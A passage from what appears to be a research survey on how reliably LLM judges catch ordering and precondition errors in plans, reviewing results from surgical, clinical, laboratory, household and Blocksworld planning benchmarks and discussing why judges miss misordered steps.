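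These objections don't excuse every missed error. Injecting dye before the clamp defeats the purpose of the test, and the prompt appears to summarise that phase as clamping, injecting and assessing, in that order. Claude had the same prompt as the others and caught 57 of the ordering errors, far more than its general strictness would explain, so at least one model could draw on much of the necessary knowledge. The figures of 11% and 18% are best read as how Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 perform with a lenient prompt and no ordering rules, not as estimates of what either could do with the rules. Still, people often use judges in roughly this way, since someone who could write down every ordering constraint would have less need for a judge.

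The models are also no longer current. No one seems to have tested later models, such as GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-6-luna or Claude Sonnet 5, on the same 390 plans. Newer models may well do better, but GPT-4o had a higher count than GPT 5.2, which is a reason not to assume so.

### Similarity to a reference plan

The traditional alternative to an LLM judge is to calculate how closely a plan resembles a reference plan. This takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and requires no model. Li and colleagues tested three similarity measures, using the standard sequence for each phase as the reference and counting a plan as valid if it scored at least 0.7.

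Normalized edit distance counts the step insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one plan into another, relative to length. The Jaccard index divides the number of items two plans share by the number that appear in either. Relative order accuracy measures how many pairs of steps are in the same order in both plans.

Suppose the reference plan for the leak test is tube, clamp, dye, inspection. The table scores two other plans against it, using the simplest version of each measure. Subtracting edit distance from 1 turns it into a similarity.

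| Plan | Edit similarity | Jaccard index | Pairs in the reference order | Under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, dye, clamp, inspection | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 | Invalid |
| Tube, clamp, bleeding control, rinsing, dye, inspection | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Valid |

Edit distance rejects both plans because it can't distinguish a dangerous swap from two harmless additions. Pairwise order accepts both because only one of the first plan's six pairs is reversed, although that is the pair that matters. The Jaccard index accepts the plan with the dangerous swap and rejects the one with the harmless additions.

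The real results were similar. Edit distance caught 62 of the 71 ordering errors but accepted only 36 of the 191 valid plans, for a J of 0.06. Relative order accuracy accepted 178 valid plans but caught only 8 ordering errors, for a J of 0.04. The Jaccard index caught 33 ordering errors and accepted 77 valid plans, for a J of −0.13, so it accepted misordered plans at a higher rate than valid ones. A different pass mark would change the balance between the two kinds of mistake, but these measures still wouldn't distinguish the pairs of steps whose order matters from those whose order doesn't.

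All six LLM judges had a higher J than the best similarity measure, though Hulu-Med's lead was negligible. Edit distance caught more of the ordering errors than Claude did (87% versus 80%), but it also rejected four out of five valid plans.

### Cleaning up household action sequences

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, but they were looking for different errors. They wanted to clean up recordings from TEACh, a dataset in which people control a simulated household robot. People wander about, pick up things they don't need and switch appliances on and off pointlessly, and a robot trained on these recordings may learn to do the same.

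Researchers took 1,408 actions from 100 recordings of 15 household tasks and marked by hand which actions were unnecessary and where one was missing. An LLM judge read each sequence and its goal, then labelled actions for removal and described any that were missing. In a second experiment, another model revised the sequence in response, and the two models repeated this for up to five rounds.

Hariharan and colleagues report recall, the share of errors the judge found, and precision, the share of its objections that were right. The ranges in the last two columns cover the four models that did the revising.

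| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, repeated | Precision, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Rule-based program | 22% | 71% | not tested | not tested |

The paper reports up to 90% recall and 100% precision, but no judge achieved both. GPT o4-mini reached 90% recall with 80% precision in the same pairing, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but missed about a third of the errors. Repeating the process also helped less consistently than the paper suggests. It raised Gemini 2.5's recall by at least ten percentage points, but DeepSeek-R1 never improved on its single pass and usually did slightly worse.

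Hariharan and colleagues give the same figures in their conference presentation as in the paper, but in the presentation they describe 96.5% of plans as "fixed" within three rounds. In the paper, this is the share of sequences that had stopped changing by then. A sequence stops changing when the judge has no more objections, so it may still contain errors the judge missed.

None of this measures how well the judge detects ordering errors. The judge had labels for actions to remove and for missing actions, but none for misplaced actions. It did catch some ordering errors, such as switching a microwave off before switching it on, and handled them by removing the premature action. That works for a pointless button press, but it would be dangerous if the Saturday plan put replacing the socket before switching off the circuit. A judge could reasonably call the late switch-off useless and remove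 it, which would turn an ordering error into a content error and leave the plan with no instruction to switch off the power.

The judges missed cases in which a person picked something up early and used it only much later. These early pickups were inefficient rather than invalid, but noticing them requires connecting two distant steps, as does checking many ordering constraints. Judges also removed actions that the task needed. In one recording, a person setting the table puts down one plate, then picks up another and puts it down too. The judge flagged the second pickup as redundant, but deleting it would leave one diner without a plate. The log calls both objects "Plate", so the judge had little evidence that they were different.

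Hariharan and colleagues give examples of these mistakes but don't count them. They acknowledge that the hand labels involve some subjective judgment about what is necessary. All four judges are models from 2025.

### A missing blood test

The best evidence that judges can detect an unmet precondition comes from a simulated electronic health record system. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 193 correct action sequences from this system and made 416 copies, each with one error. In 38 copies, the software agent orders a treatment or test without first looking up the laboratory result it depends on. Six open judges detected this error 95% of the time when given the agent's actions, its reasoning and the system's responses.

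Judges detected errors at a high rate, but they also flagged many of the correct originals. Ghafouri measures paired discrimination, which is how often a judge flags the faulty copies minus how often it flags the correct originals. For errors involving missing steps or misused clinical evidence, it was between 0.45 and 0.74. If judges flagged 95% of the copies with a missing laboratory check and discrimination was at most 0.74, they must have flagged at least a fifth of the matching originals. Their average false-alarm rate across all correct sequences was only 6%, so judges seem more likely to flag requests that depend on a laboratory result, even when the agent has checked it.

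A deleted laboratory check is also a content error, because the order appears with no laboratory result before or after it. If the agent had placed the order first and looked up the result afterwards, every expected action would have been present, as in the leak test with the late clamp. Ghafouri didn't test this version. A judge could be good at catching the deletion and still miss the reordering, so the 95% doesn't contradict the surgical result.

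The judges' accuracy depended heavily on what they could see. When shown only the agent's final answer, they could not tell faulty sequences from correct ones, and they flagged 56% of the correct ones. They could not be expected to catch the 38 skipped checks this way, because skipping a check does not change the answer. The benchmark's own grading program accepted all 38 for much the same reason, while a stricter program that examined the steps caught them all.

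Ghafouri also found that the medical model MedGemma 27B scored lower on discrimination than the general model of the same size (0.73 against 0.81). Together with Hulu-Med's poor result in surgery, this suggests that medical knowledge doesn't make up for a lack of careful checking.

### Laboratory protocols

Biology protocols have many ordering constraints. For example, a frozen sample must be thawed before it goes into the centrifuge. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,649 short protocols, about half of which had inserted errors. The judges included GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both newer than any model in the surgical study.

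The main problem here was false alarms. GPT-6-luna caught 75% of the faulty protocols but rejected 43% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.32. Claude Sonnet 5 also caught about 75% but rejected 50% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.26. Qwen3.8-flash-next caught only 51% of the faulty protocols but rejected just 10% of the correct ones, for a higher J of 0.41. So newer models can reject too many correct protocols, the opposite of Gemini 3 Pro's failure, though part of the difference may come from the instructions and the labels. For example, Shao and colleagues don't count an omitted optional detail as an error, but a strict judge might. Language models also helped to write the labels, and people reviewed only some of them.

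Longer plans are more likely to trigger false alarms. GPT-6-luna flagged about 8% of the correct steps. If these errors were independent, a judge with the same error rate that rejected any plan with a flagged step would reject about 30% of correct four-step plans and more than 80% of correct twenty-step plans.

One of the study's four error types, the "state" error, is close to an ordering error. It is a step that needs an object or condition that earlier steps haven't established or that is no longer available. Shao and colleagues trained their own model, BioPRM, to find errors, and overall it did much better than the prompted judges, with a J of 0.70. But it found and correctly identified only 102 of 208 state errors (49%), and did better on wrong actions, materials and quantities. This may be partly because state errors were the rarest type in the training data. Shao and colleagues don't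 break down the prompted judges' results by type, so it's unclear whether GPT-6-luna has the same weakness.

Many kinds of change to a protocol cause these state errors, and reordering is at most one of them. Another laboratory benchmark, *LabCompiler* (2026), has 2,000 altered protocols in four equal groups: replaced quantities or reagents, deleted steps, inconsistencies between steps, and ambiguous instructions. No group consists of protocols whose steps are correct but in the wrong order.

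### Everyday instructions and office work

There is good evidence about how well models can put everyday instructions in order, a task related to judging plans. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could restore the original order of shuffled wikiHow instructions. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, got 63.0% exactly right, and the best score on procedures with nine or more steps was 33.1%. These scores probably understate how well the models can order steps, because many procedures have several valid orders and only the original one counted. Judging is also a different task, because a judge only has to notice when an order doesn't work, not reconstruct one.

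Rahmani and colleagues also used an LLM judge to score complete plans, and it passed 92.1% of GPT-5.6-sol's plans. Their guidelines allow the order to differ from the reference as long as the plan keeps the necessary actions. This lets valid variants pass, but a judge that applies the rule literally will also pass a plan that puts the dye before the clamp. The 92.1% pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the steps were in the right order.

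In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) reordered the steps of wikiHow procedures and tested whether a plain LLM judge still approved of them. The judge withdrew its approval from 72% of the procedures whose new order broke a dependency between steps, and from 27% of those whose new order did not.

Business processes have provided suitable test material for longer. *DABL* (2024) generated more than 1.5 million normal sequences of office activities from models of real processes, then created faulty ones by disrupting the order or combining mutually exclusive activities. DABL is a model trained to find such anomalies, so its results don't show how well a general-purpose judge would do. *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (2025) sets two versions of the task. In one, the model decides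 whether a whole sequence makes sense. In the other, it considers pairs of activities, such as rejecting a purchase order and then creating an invoice for it. The second version is more useful to an auditor because it shows which constraint the model missed.

### Four recurring mistakes

The same few mistakes turn up in different fields. The right-hand column gives an equivalent for each in the Saturday plan.

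| Mistake | Observed case | Equivalent in the Saturday plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a complete but misordered plan | Dye before the clamp | Replacing the socket and then switching off the circuit |
| Rejecting a valid variant | Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rejection of 73 valid surgical plans | Objecting to a plan that digs the hole before starting on the socket |
| Missing a link between distant steps | An object picked up long before its use | Overlooking that someone switched the circuit back on well before the socket work |
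| Flagging legitimate repetition | The second plate | Removing the second hole from a plan to plant two saplings |

For the first two mistakes, the evidence includes reasonable counts, at least in surgery. For the other two, it consists of examples from household recordings. Measuring those two would require plans that differ only in the distance between dependent steps or in the number of necessary repetitions.

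## Results on planning problems with exact answers

The judges in the surgical study were not given many of the ordering rules, so some of their mistakes may have come from missing information. Planning puzzles avoid this problem because the prompt usually states every precondition and effect. A plan validator also checks whether the plan works, so there is no doubt about which verdicts are wrong.

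### Blocksworld

The best-known of these puzzles is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another one, put a block down on the table, or stack a block on another one. In the plain-English rules reprinted in *ARBOR* (2026), the hand can hold only one block at a time, and it can lift a block, or stack another one on it, only if nothing is already on top of it.

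Suppose block A is on block B, block C is beside them, and the goal is to have B on C. The hand unstacks A, puts it on the table, picks up B and stacks it on C. This is the only one of the 24 possible orders of these four steps that works. The hand can't pick up B first because A is on top of it, and it can't pick up B right after unstacking A because it is still holding A.

### GPT-4 checks its own plans

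In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 solve 100 Blocksworld problems and check its own plans. If GPT-4 judged a plan wrong, it explained why and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The plan validator VAL then checked the final plans.

| | GPT-4 accepts | GPT-4 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 55 valid plans | 54 | 1 |
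| 45 invalid plans | 38 | 7 |

GPT-4 judged 61 of the 100 plans correctly. It accepted 98% of the valid plans but detected only 16% of the invalid ones, for a Youden's J of 0.14.

However, the 16% covers only the final plan for each problem, and the process usually stopped because GPT-4 had accepted that plan. A judge that caught half of all invalid plans would still have a detection rate of zero on the final ones if it could keep asking for new plans until it accepted one. GPT-4 went through an average of 3.48 rounds per problem, so it must have rejected about 248 earlier plans, but Valmeekam and colleagues don't report how many of those were invalid. Its detection rate on all the plans it judged could therefore have been much higher. Its approval was still unreliable, since 38 of the 92 plans it accepted (41%) didn't work.

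Checking its own plans helped GPT-4 a little. It solved 40 problems when its first plan was final and 55 with self-critique, though some of this gain may come from having more attempts. It solved 88 when VAL checked its plans instead. Most of that improvement came from accurate verdicts rather than detailed explanations. In a test on 50 problems, GPT-4 solved 74% when VAL reported only whether each plan was valid, and 86% when VAL also reported the first error. Reporting every error didn't raise the figure further.

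### Four possible verdicts

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, a benchmark first released in 2024, extended this kind of testing to 13 planning domains and seven types of question. For the validation questions, a model reads a starting state, a goal and a sequence of actions. It then chooses one of four verdicts:

- the sequence contains a malformed action, such as boarding a car onto an aeroplane in a domain that only has ferries
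- every action is well formed, but one is impossible when its turn comes
- every action is possible, but the sequence doesn't reach the goal
- the sequence is a working plan.

Guessing would score 25%. A yes-or-no version asks about one of these properties at a time, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of validation questions that each of three models answered correctly. "With examples" means that the prompt included two worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

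| Model | Four verdicts, with examples | Four verdicts, without | Yes or no, with examples | Yes or no, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 37.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.9 | 50.0 | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| o1-preview | 63.1 | 70.8 | 90.0 | 88.5 |

The last of these, o1-preview, was OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. With examples, it scored at least 85% on each of the other six types of multiple-choice question, so validation was clearly its weakest. Kokel and colleagues also describe validation as the hardest type for GPT-4o, with a score of 52.5%. But their results tables give 52.5% as the score for questions about whether an action could ever become possible, and validation is slightly higher at 53.8%.

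The yes-or-no scores matter more for a judge that only has to accept or reject a plan. They suggest that o1-preview was much better at detecting a problem than at classifying it. But the 90% figure combines three questions and includes sequences with nothing wrong, so it isn't a detection rate.

ACPBench also doesn't test ordering errors directly, because Kokel and colleagues made faulty sequences by replacing actions rather than moving them. When they inserted an impossible action, they cut the sequence off there, so the error is always in the last step. A misordered plan is harder to spot because it can fail at the second step and then continue plausibly to the goal.

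Training helped mainly in the domains it covered. Kokel and colleagues trained a small model with 8 billion parameters on questions from eight of the domains. The model then chose the right verdict 87.5% of the time in those domains, but only 54% of the time in the other five. A company that trains a judge on its own procedures should therefore test it again before using it on a new kind of procedure.

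### Must this step come first?

A judge of ordinary instructions has to work out which steps depend on each other before it can check their order. *CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests this skill with 2,840 questions about 57 recipes. Each question asks whether one step must happen before or after another. Annotators linked the steps of each recipe in a graph, and a program marks the correct answer as yes if a chain of links connects the two steps. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions.

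The main score is the average of two F1 scores, one for dependent pairs of steps and one for independent pairs. When models gave only an answer, the best score was about 0.59, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. When they also explained their answer afterwards, the best score in the main comparison was 0.73, from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Lal and colleagues tested o1-preview just before publication, and it scored 0.80.

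Most models marked too many pairs of steps as dependent. When GPT-4o answered without an explanation, it correctly labelled 92% of the dependent pairs but only 19% of the independent ones, which a cook could do in either order, for a J of 0.11. With explanations, it correctly labelled 86% of the dependent pairs and 57% of the independent ones, for a J of 0.43.

The same tendency could explain both this result and the surgical one, in which most judges were too lenient about order, although the two look like opposites. The recipes list their steps in a working order, so a model that treats the order it is given as necessary will report too many dependencies. Given a misordered plan, the same model will treat that order as correct too.

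Lal and colleagues suspected something similar, so they swapped the positions of independent steps and asked the same questions about the same positions. A model that used only position would have given the same answers. GPT-4o changed its answer 52% of the time, so it must also have used the steps' content. Perhaps it treats the usual order as required, as human graders sometimes do.

The models also gave contradictory answers about the same pair of steps. If step 8 must come before step 10, then step 10 must come after step 8. GPT-4o answered both versions of the question the same way 80% of the time, o1-preview 85%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 46%. GPT-4o's score overstates its reliability, because a model that nearly always answers yes will rarely contradict itself. With explanations, GPT-4o became more accurate, but its consistency fell to 67%.

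In 40% of a sample of 50 wrong answers, GPT-4o missed a dependency that ran through an intermediate step. For example, it answered that cooling the shortcakes didn't depend on mixing the flour, although the flour has to be mixed into dough and the dough baked before the shortcakes can cool.

StepBench, which had newer models reorder shuffled wikiHow instructions, also tests whether they can spot a wrong step. Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step of each procedure with a step from another procedure on a similar topic and asked the model to identify the replacement. Gemini 3 Flash did best, finding 71.1% of the wrong steps. GPT-5.6-sol, the best model at restoring the order, found 66.5%.

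Wrong steps were easier to find in longer procedures, but the correct order was harder to restore. Gemini 3 Flash found 68.5% of the wrong steps in four-step procedures and 80.3% in procedures with nine or more steps, presumably because a step that doesn't belong stands out more when there is more context. GPT-5.6-sol restored the order of 86.8% of two-step procedures, but only about a third of those with nine or more steps. So a judge that is good at finding content errors in long plans may still be poor at finding ordering errors in them.

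Neither task measures false alarms, because every procedure in the first contains a wrong step and every procedure in the second is shuffled. Even a perfect model might not score 100%, because only 81.5% of a sample of 200 reference procedures were considered correct by most annotators.

Models may also remember the order of some older articles. Rahmani and colleagues repeated the tests on articles created in 2026, after nearly all the models were released. After adjustment for topic and length, average accuracy at restoring the order fell by 8.3 percentage points, while accuracy at finding the wrong step fell by only 0.6. Other differences between the two sets of articles could explain part of the decline.

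### Models that plan as well as planners

Language models have become much better at producing plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with newer models, compares language models with classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a valid plan. The comparison uses 360 new problems, generated for the study in eight domains from an international planning competition. VAL checked every plan from the language models.

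| Solver | Type | Problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 |

These problems were much harder than the ones GPT-4 faced in 2023. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps in another domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems after Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings. In a domain about planetary rovers, however, it solved only 16 of 45 problems, while LAMA solved 34. The classical planners also ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed far more computing power.

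The study measures only how well models produce plans. VAL checked whether the plans were valid, so the results don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could have recognised its own failures on the other 115 problems.

### The argument over self-critique

The 2023 result became a standard argument against letting models check their own plans. A follow-up with two of the same authors, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024), found much the same pattern. The model solved 55% of Blocksworld problems using self-critique and 87% using a perfect checker.

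Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) then reported a much better result in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a plan, criticise it and try again, up to ten times. On problems with three to five blocks, its success rate rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, or to 89.3% when it criticised each plan five times and took a majority vote. With a perfect checker, it would have reached 91.5%. Without voting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%.

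Much of the gain depended on how the model checked each plan. The full prompt told it to look up each action's preconditions, verify that they held, and write out the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of this prompt and measured the effect on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. The model solved about 56% of these problems at the first attempt.

| What the critic received | Solved after up to ten rounds |
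|---|---|
| A request to check the plan by reasoning step by step | 57.5% |
| A request to verify each action | 64.0% |
| The three-part check, without the puzzle's rules | 74.4% |
| The three-part check and the rules | 79.5% |
| The three-part check, the rules, eight worked examples and a vote of five | 84.6% |

A general request for step-by-step reasoning therefore barely helped, while the full procedure raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. The model did fairly well without the rules, probably because it already knew Blocksworld from its training data. It would be much less likely to know one hospital's protocol.

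Wrongly accepted plans were still by far the most common error, and wrongly rejected ones were rare. On similar problems with three to seven blocks, self-critique without voting had a success rate of 79.5%, which a perfect checker would have raised to 92.7%. These are also success rates for the whole process, so they depend on the model's ability to write a better plan after a rejection and don't measure the critic's detection rate.

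*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reached a more negative conclusion. It tested four models as agents in simulated planning problems, where one impossible action ended the attempt. In one version, a second call to the same model acted as a critic, reviewing each action before the agent carried it out. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable problems with the critic and 67% without it, and the critic didn't raise any model's success rate. It objected often, and each objection used up part of a limited budget, so 15.0% of attempts ran out of budget, compared with 0.6% without a critic.

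Both studies used GPT-4o, so their results probably differ mostly because of the method. Bohnet and colleagues' critic worked through a whole plan and wrote out the state after each action. The agents' critic judged one proposed action from the history of the attempt and couldn't query the simulator for the current state. Bohnet and colleagues also gave the planner 16 worked examples, while the agents had none, and a critic can help only if the planner can fix its own mistakes. The agents' results may not hold for newer models, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose models that weren't trained for long reasoning.

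Tracking the state doesn't always help. *ProRAC* (2025) had GPT-4o update the state action by action on ACPBench questions from six domains. On the four-verdict validation questions, its score rose from 40% to 90% in the ferry domain and from 40% to 80% in logistics, but fell from 90% to 30% in a mining domain. Its average over the six domains rose only from 57% to 58%. Each domain seems to have had ten questions, so the changes in individual domains are imprecise.

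Newer reasoning models look better at this kind of checking. *ACPBench Hard* (2026), from the same group as ACPBench, replaces the multiple-choice options with open questions, and nearly all the models in the original tests scored below 65%. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, on the same benchmark. With reasoning switched on, it correctly identified the first invalid step in 93.1% of the 130 validation questions.

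This is the best evidence so far that a current model can apply preconditions reliably when the prompt includes them. But the model has to answer with a step number, and the instructions, unlike those for some other tasks in the benchmark, don't include "none" as an option. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the model would accept a valid plan. Finding an error that is known to exist is also easier than deciding whether a plan has one.

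### Why a good planner can be a poor judge

In theory, checking a plan should be easier than finding one, because a checker goes through the steps once, while a planner may have to search an enormous number of possible sequences. Valmeekam and colleagues doubted that this applies to language models, arguing that a model that retrieves approximate answers from its training data gains nothing from a task being simpler to compute.

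The newer results support the theory more, but they also show how uneven these skills are. The Qwen model that found 93.1% of the invalid steps correctly listed the possible actions in a given state only 39.2% of the time. It scored 6.9% on questions about whether an action could ever become possible.

Huang and colleagues found that two separate abilities best explained the answers of three families of models. The first is following the effects of individual actions, and the second is working out what could eventually happen across many possible sequences of actions. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but barely changed the second, and strength in one didn't make up for weakness in the other. Checking a plan relies mainly on the first ability, while finding one can require both, so a model's score on one task is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

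A planner can also choose an easy route. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. This can take extra steps, but it is hard to get wrong. A judge, however, has to follow whatever route the plan takes, including a strange one that works or a familiar one with two steps swapped.

Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own verdicts were right only 50% of the time. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, so its higher accuracy doesn't prove that the models already represented whether an answer was valid, but it suggests that their verdicts made poor use of the information they had.

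Finally, a judge must be able to reject a plan, and producing plans gives a model little practice at that. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included problems with no solution, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck was missing. Across all models and methods, the systems recognised that these problems were unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They made the opposite mistake, declaring a solvable problem impossible, once in 1,440 attempts. The agents with a critic did not recognise an unsolvable problem in any of 40 attempts.

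## Why judges miss ordering errors

An LLM judge might accept a misordered plan for at least five reasons:

1. It checks which steps are present but not when they happen.
2. It takes the order on the page as evidence of the right order.
3. It doesn't know the ordering constraint.
4. It knows the constraint but doesn't apply it.
5. It loses track of the state over a long plan.

The right remedy depends on why a judge misses an error. Adding an ordering constraint to the prompt should help if the judge lacks that information, but may do nothing if the judge has failed to track the state over forty steps. Several causes can also affect the same judge. Few researchers have tested why plan judges make errors, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as writing plans or answering questions about stories.

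### Checking which steps are present

When ChatGPT accepted a leak test in which the dye came before the clamp, its stated reason was that all the required steps were there. Li and colleagues conclude that language models tend to give completeness more weight than order. They may be right, but a model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its verdict, which is why Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ignore such explanations in their evaluation. ChatGPT may have lacked the information that the clamp had to come first, and then produced a plausible justification.

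The verdicts are better evidence. A judge that looked only at which steps were present would reject misordered plans about as often as valid ones. All six surgical judges rejected misordered plans more often, though Gemini 3 Pro rejected only 11% of them, compared with 0.5% of valid plans. So order had some influence on the verdicts, but usually not enough to make a judge reject a misordered plan.

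A model's skill with content can also differ from its skill with order. In StepBench, Rahmani and colleagues found that two models, Command A and Qwen3 14B, restored the order of shuffled instructions about equally often (44.3% and 45.3%). But Command A picked the missing step from four options 59.1% of the time, while Qwen3 14B did so only 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A version of Command A trained for reasoning was better at ordering (51.8%) but worse at finding the missing step (43.9%).

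A tester can check for this cause by reversing an entire plan. A judge that accepts a recipe beginning with serving the dish ignores the order of steps. If it rejects the reversed recipe but accepts a plan with two steps swapped, its mistake probably has another cause too.

### Trusting the order on the page

Most texts describe events in the order they happen, so a model trained on them may tend to judge any plan as correctly ordered. The CAT-BENCH results on recipes were an early hint of this tendency.

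Stories provide a cleaner test because they can be told backwards. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) tested models on stories about chains of causes, told either from first cause to last effect or in reverse, and found that they relied on the order of telling to decide what caused what. Models avoided this shortcut when they first extracted a graph of causes and effects and then answered from the graph alone, but they used it again when they were given the story again.

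The evidence from newer models is less clear. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6-luna correctly ordered 44% of pairs of events when the story presented them chronologically and 28% when it presented them in reverse. Gemini's accuracy fell from 45% to 21%. About three quarters of the errors that these two models and DeepSeek made on reversed pairs matched the order in which the story presented the events. But after adjustment for the true relation between the events and the distance between the sentences, the effect of reversal was not statistically significant for any of the four models tested, so reversed pairs may be harder for other reasons.

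Gemini seemed to rely on a different cue, the list of events that the prompt gave along with the story. It did badly whenever this list contradicted the true order, regardless of how the story was told. This is worrying for plan judges because the plans they evaluate are also lists.

To test whether a judge is relying on the order in which steps are listed, an evaluator can take two steps out of the plan, ask the judge which must come first, then ask again with the two steps swapped. If the answer changes, the judge is relying on the listed order.

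### Not knowing the rule, or not using it

Some ordering constraints are obscure, and a judge can't apply a rule it has never learned. *KLEAR* (2026) tested which errors remain when models are given the missing knowledge, using Korean-language questions that required the same knowledge at three levels of application. At the middle level, supplying the knowledge brought seven of the eight models to at least 83% accuracy. At the hardest level, accuracy with the knowledge supplied ranged from 63% to 94%. Explaining how to apply it as well raised accuracy at that level by another 3 to 15 percentage points. The models therefore made some errors because they lacked the knowledge and others because they failed to use it even when it was in the prompt.

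LLMs can be much better at stating a rule than at using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes GPT-4o correctly explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme, failing to produce one, and then apparently recognising that its own attempt didn't rhyme. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model identified what characters in short stories knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5% of questions that required applying this knowledge to the characters' behaviour. On another set of stories, however, the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points, so the gap on one task is a poor guide to the gap on plans.

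The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap". In its example, which is closer to plan checking, a model writes a correct algorithm for a problem but fails to follow it when asked to solve the problem.

### Planning agents that ignore preconditions

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found parallel evidence in models that write plans. They gave each model a plain-English description of every action's requirements. In one of their five domains, for example, a server needed spare capacity before it could take on more traffic. Even so, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable problems contained an impossible action, depending on the prompting method. These plans made up 89% of all failures. Far fewer plans, 2.5% to 9%, contained only possible actions but missed the goal.

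The models did no better when they could act step by step and look up the current state at any time. The best success rate fell from 77.5% for plans written in advance to 40.0% for agents acting step by step, even though an agent could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out. Agents looked up the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. They never looked it up in 58% of the attempts in which they acted at all.

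The models had access to the rules, so ignorance of them can't explain these failures. The models may have either failed to apply the rules or lost track of the state, and the overall figures don't show which.

The first action of a plan can help separate failures to track state from failures to check an action against the current state, because there are no earlier changes to track. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, since updated with models such as GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, found that 58.3% of invalid plans broke a rule at the first action. They interpret this as a lack of state tracking, but it looks more like a failure to check the action against the starting state, which is given in the problem description.

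A judge may make these mistakes at a different rate, but the results show that a model can fail to apply a precondition even when the prompt states it.

### Counting and the last action

Loss of state is the cause with the most developed theory. Suppose a plan requires a valve to be open when a pump starts. The judge has to work out the valve's position from all the earlier steps, and it can do this in two ways.

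There are two ways to work out whether a valve is open at a given step in a plan. One is to start from 1 if the valve is open at the beginning and 0 if it is closed, then add 1 for every earlier "open" and subtract 1 for every earlier "close". A total above 0 suggests the valve is open. The other is to find the last earlier step that opened or closed the valve and ignore everything before it.

The two methods can disagree if someone opens a valve that is already open:

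| Step | Running total | Counting suggests | The valve is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | Closed | Closed |
| Open | 1 | Open | Open |
| Open | 2 | Open | Open |
| Close | 1 | Open | Closed |

The second "open" changed nothing but still added 1. Counting therefore approves starting the pump against a closed valve.

Counting would have worked if the rules had allowed "open" only on a closed valve and "close" only on an open one. Valid steps would then alternate, and the total would always be 0 or 1. The judge would reject this plan at the second "open", before the total could become wrong.

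Instructions written for people often include steps that may change nothing. "Make sure the valve is open" is a sensible step even if the valve is probably open already, and safety procedures contain many such steps.

### What transformers can learn to verify

Sarrof and colleagues used this distinction to analyse transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. They asked whether a transformer trained to check short plans could also check longer ones, an ability called length generalisation. Training can't cover every possible length, so a model without this ability hasn't fully learned to check plans, even if it does well on the lengths it was trained on.

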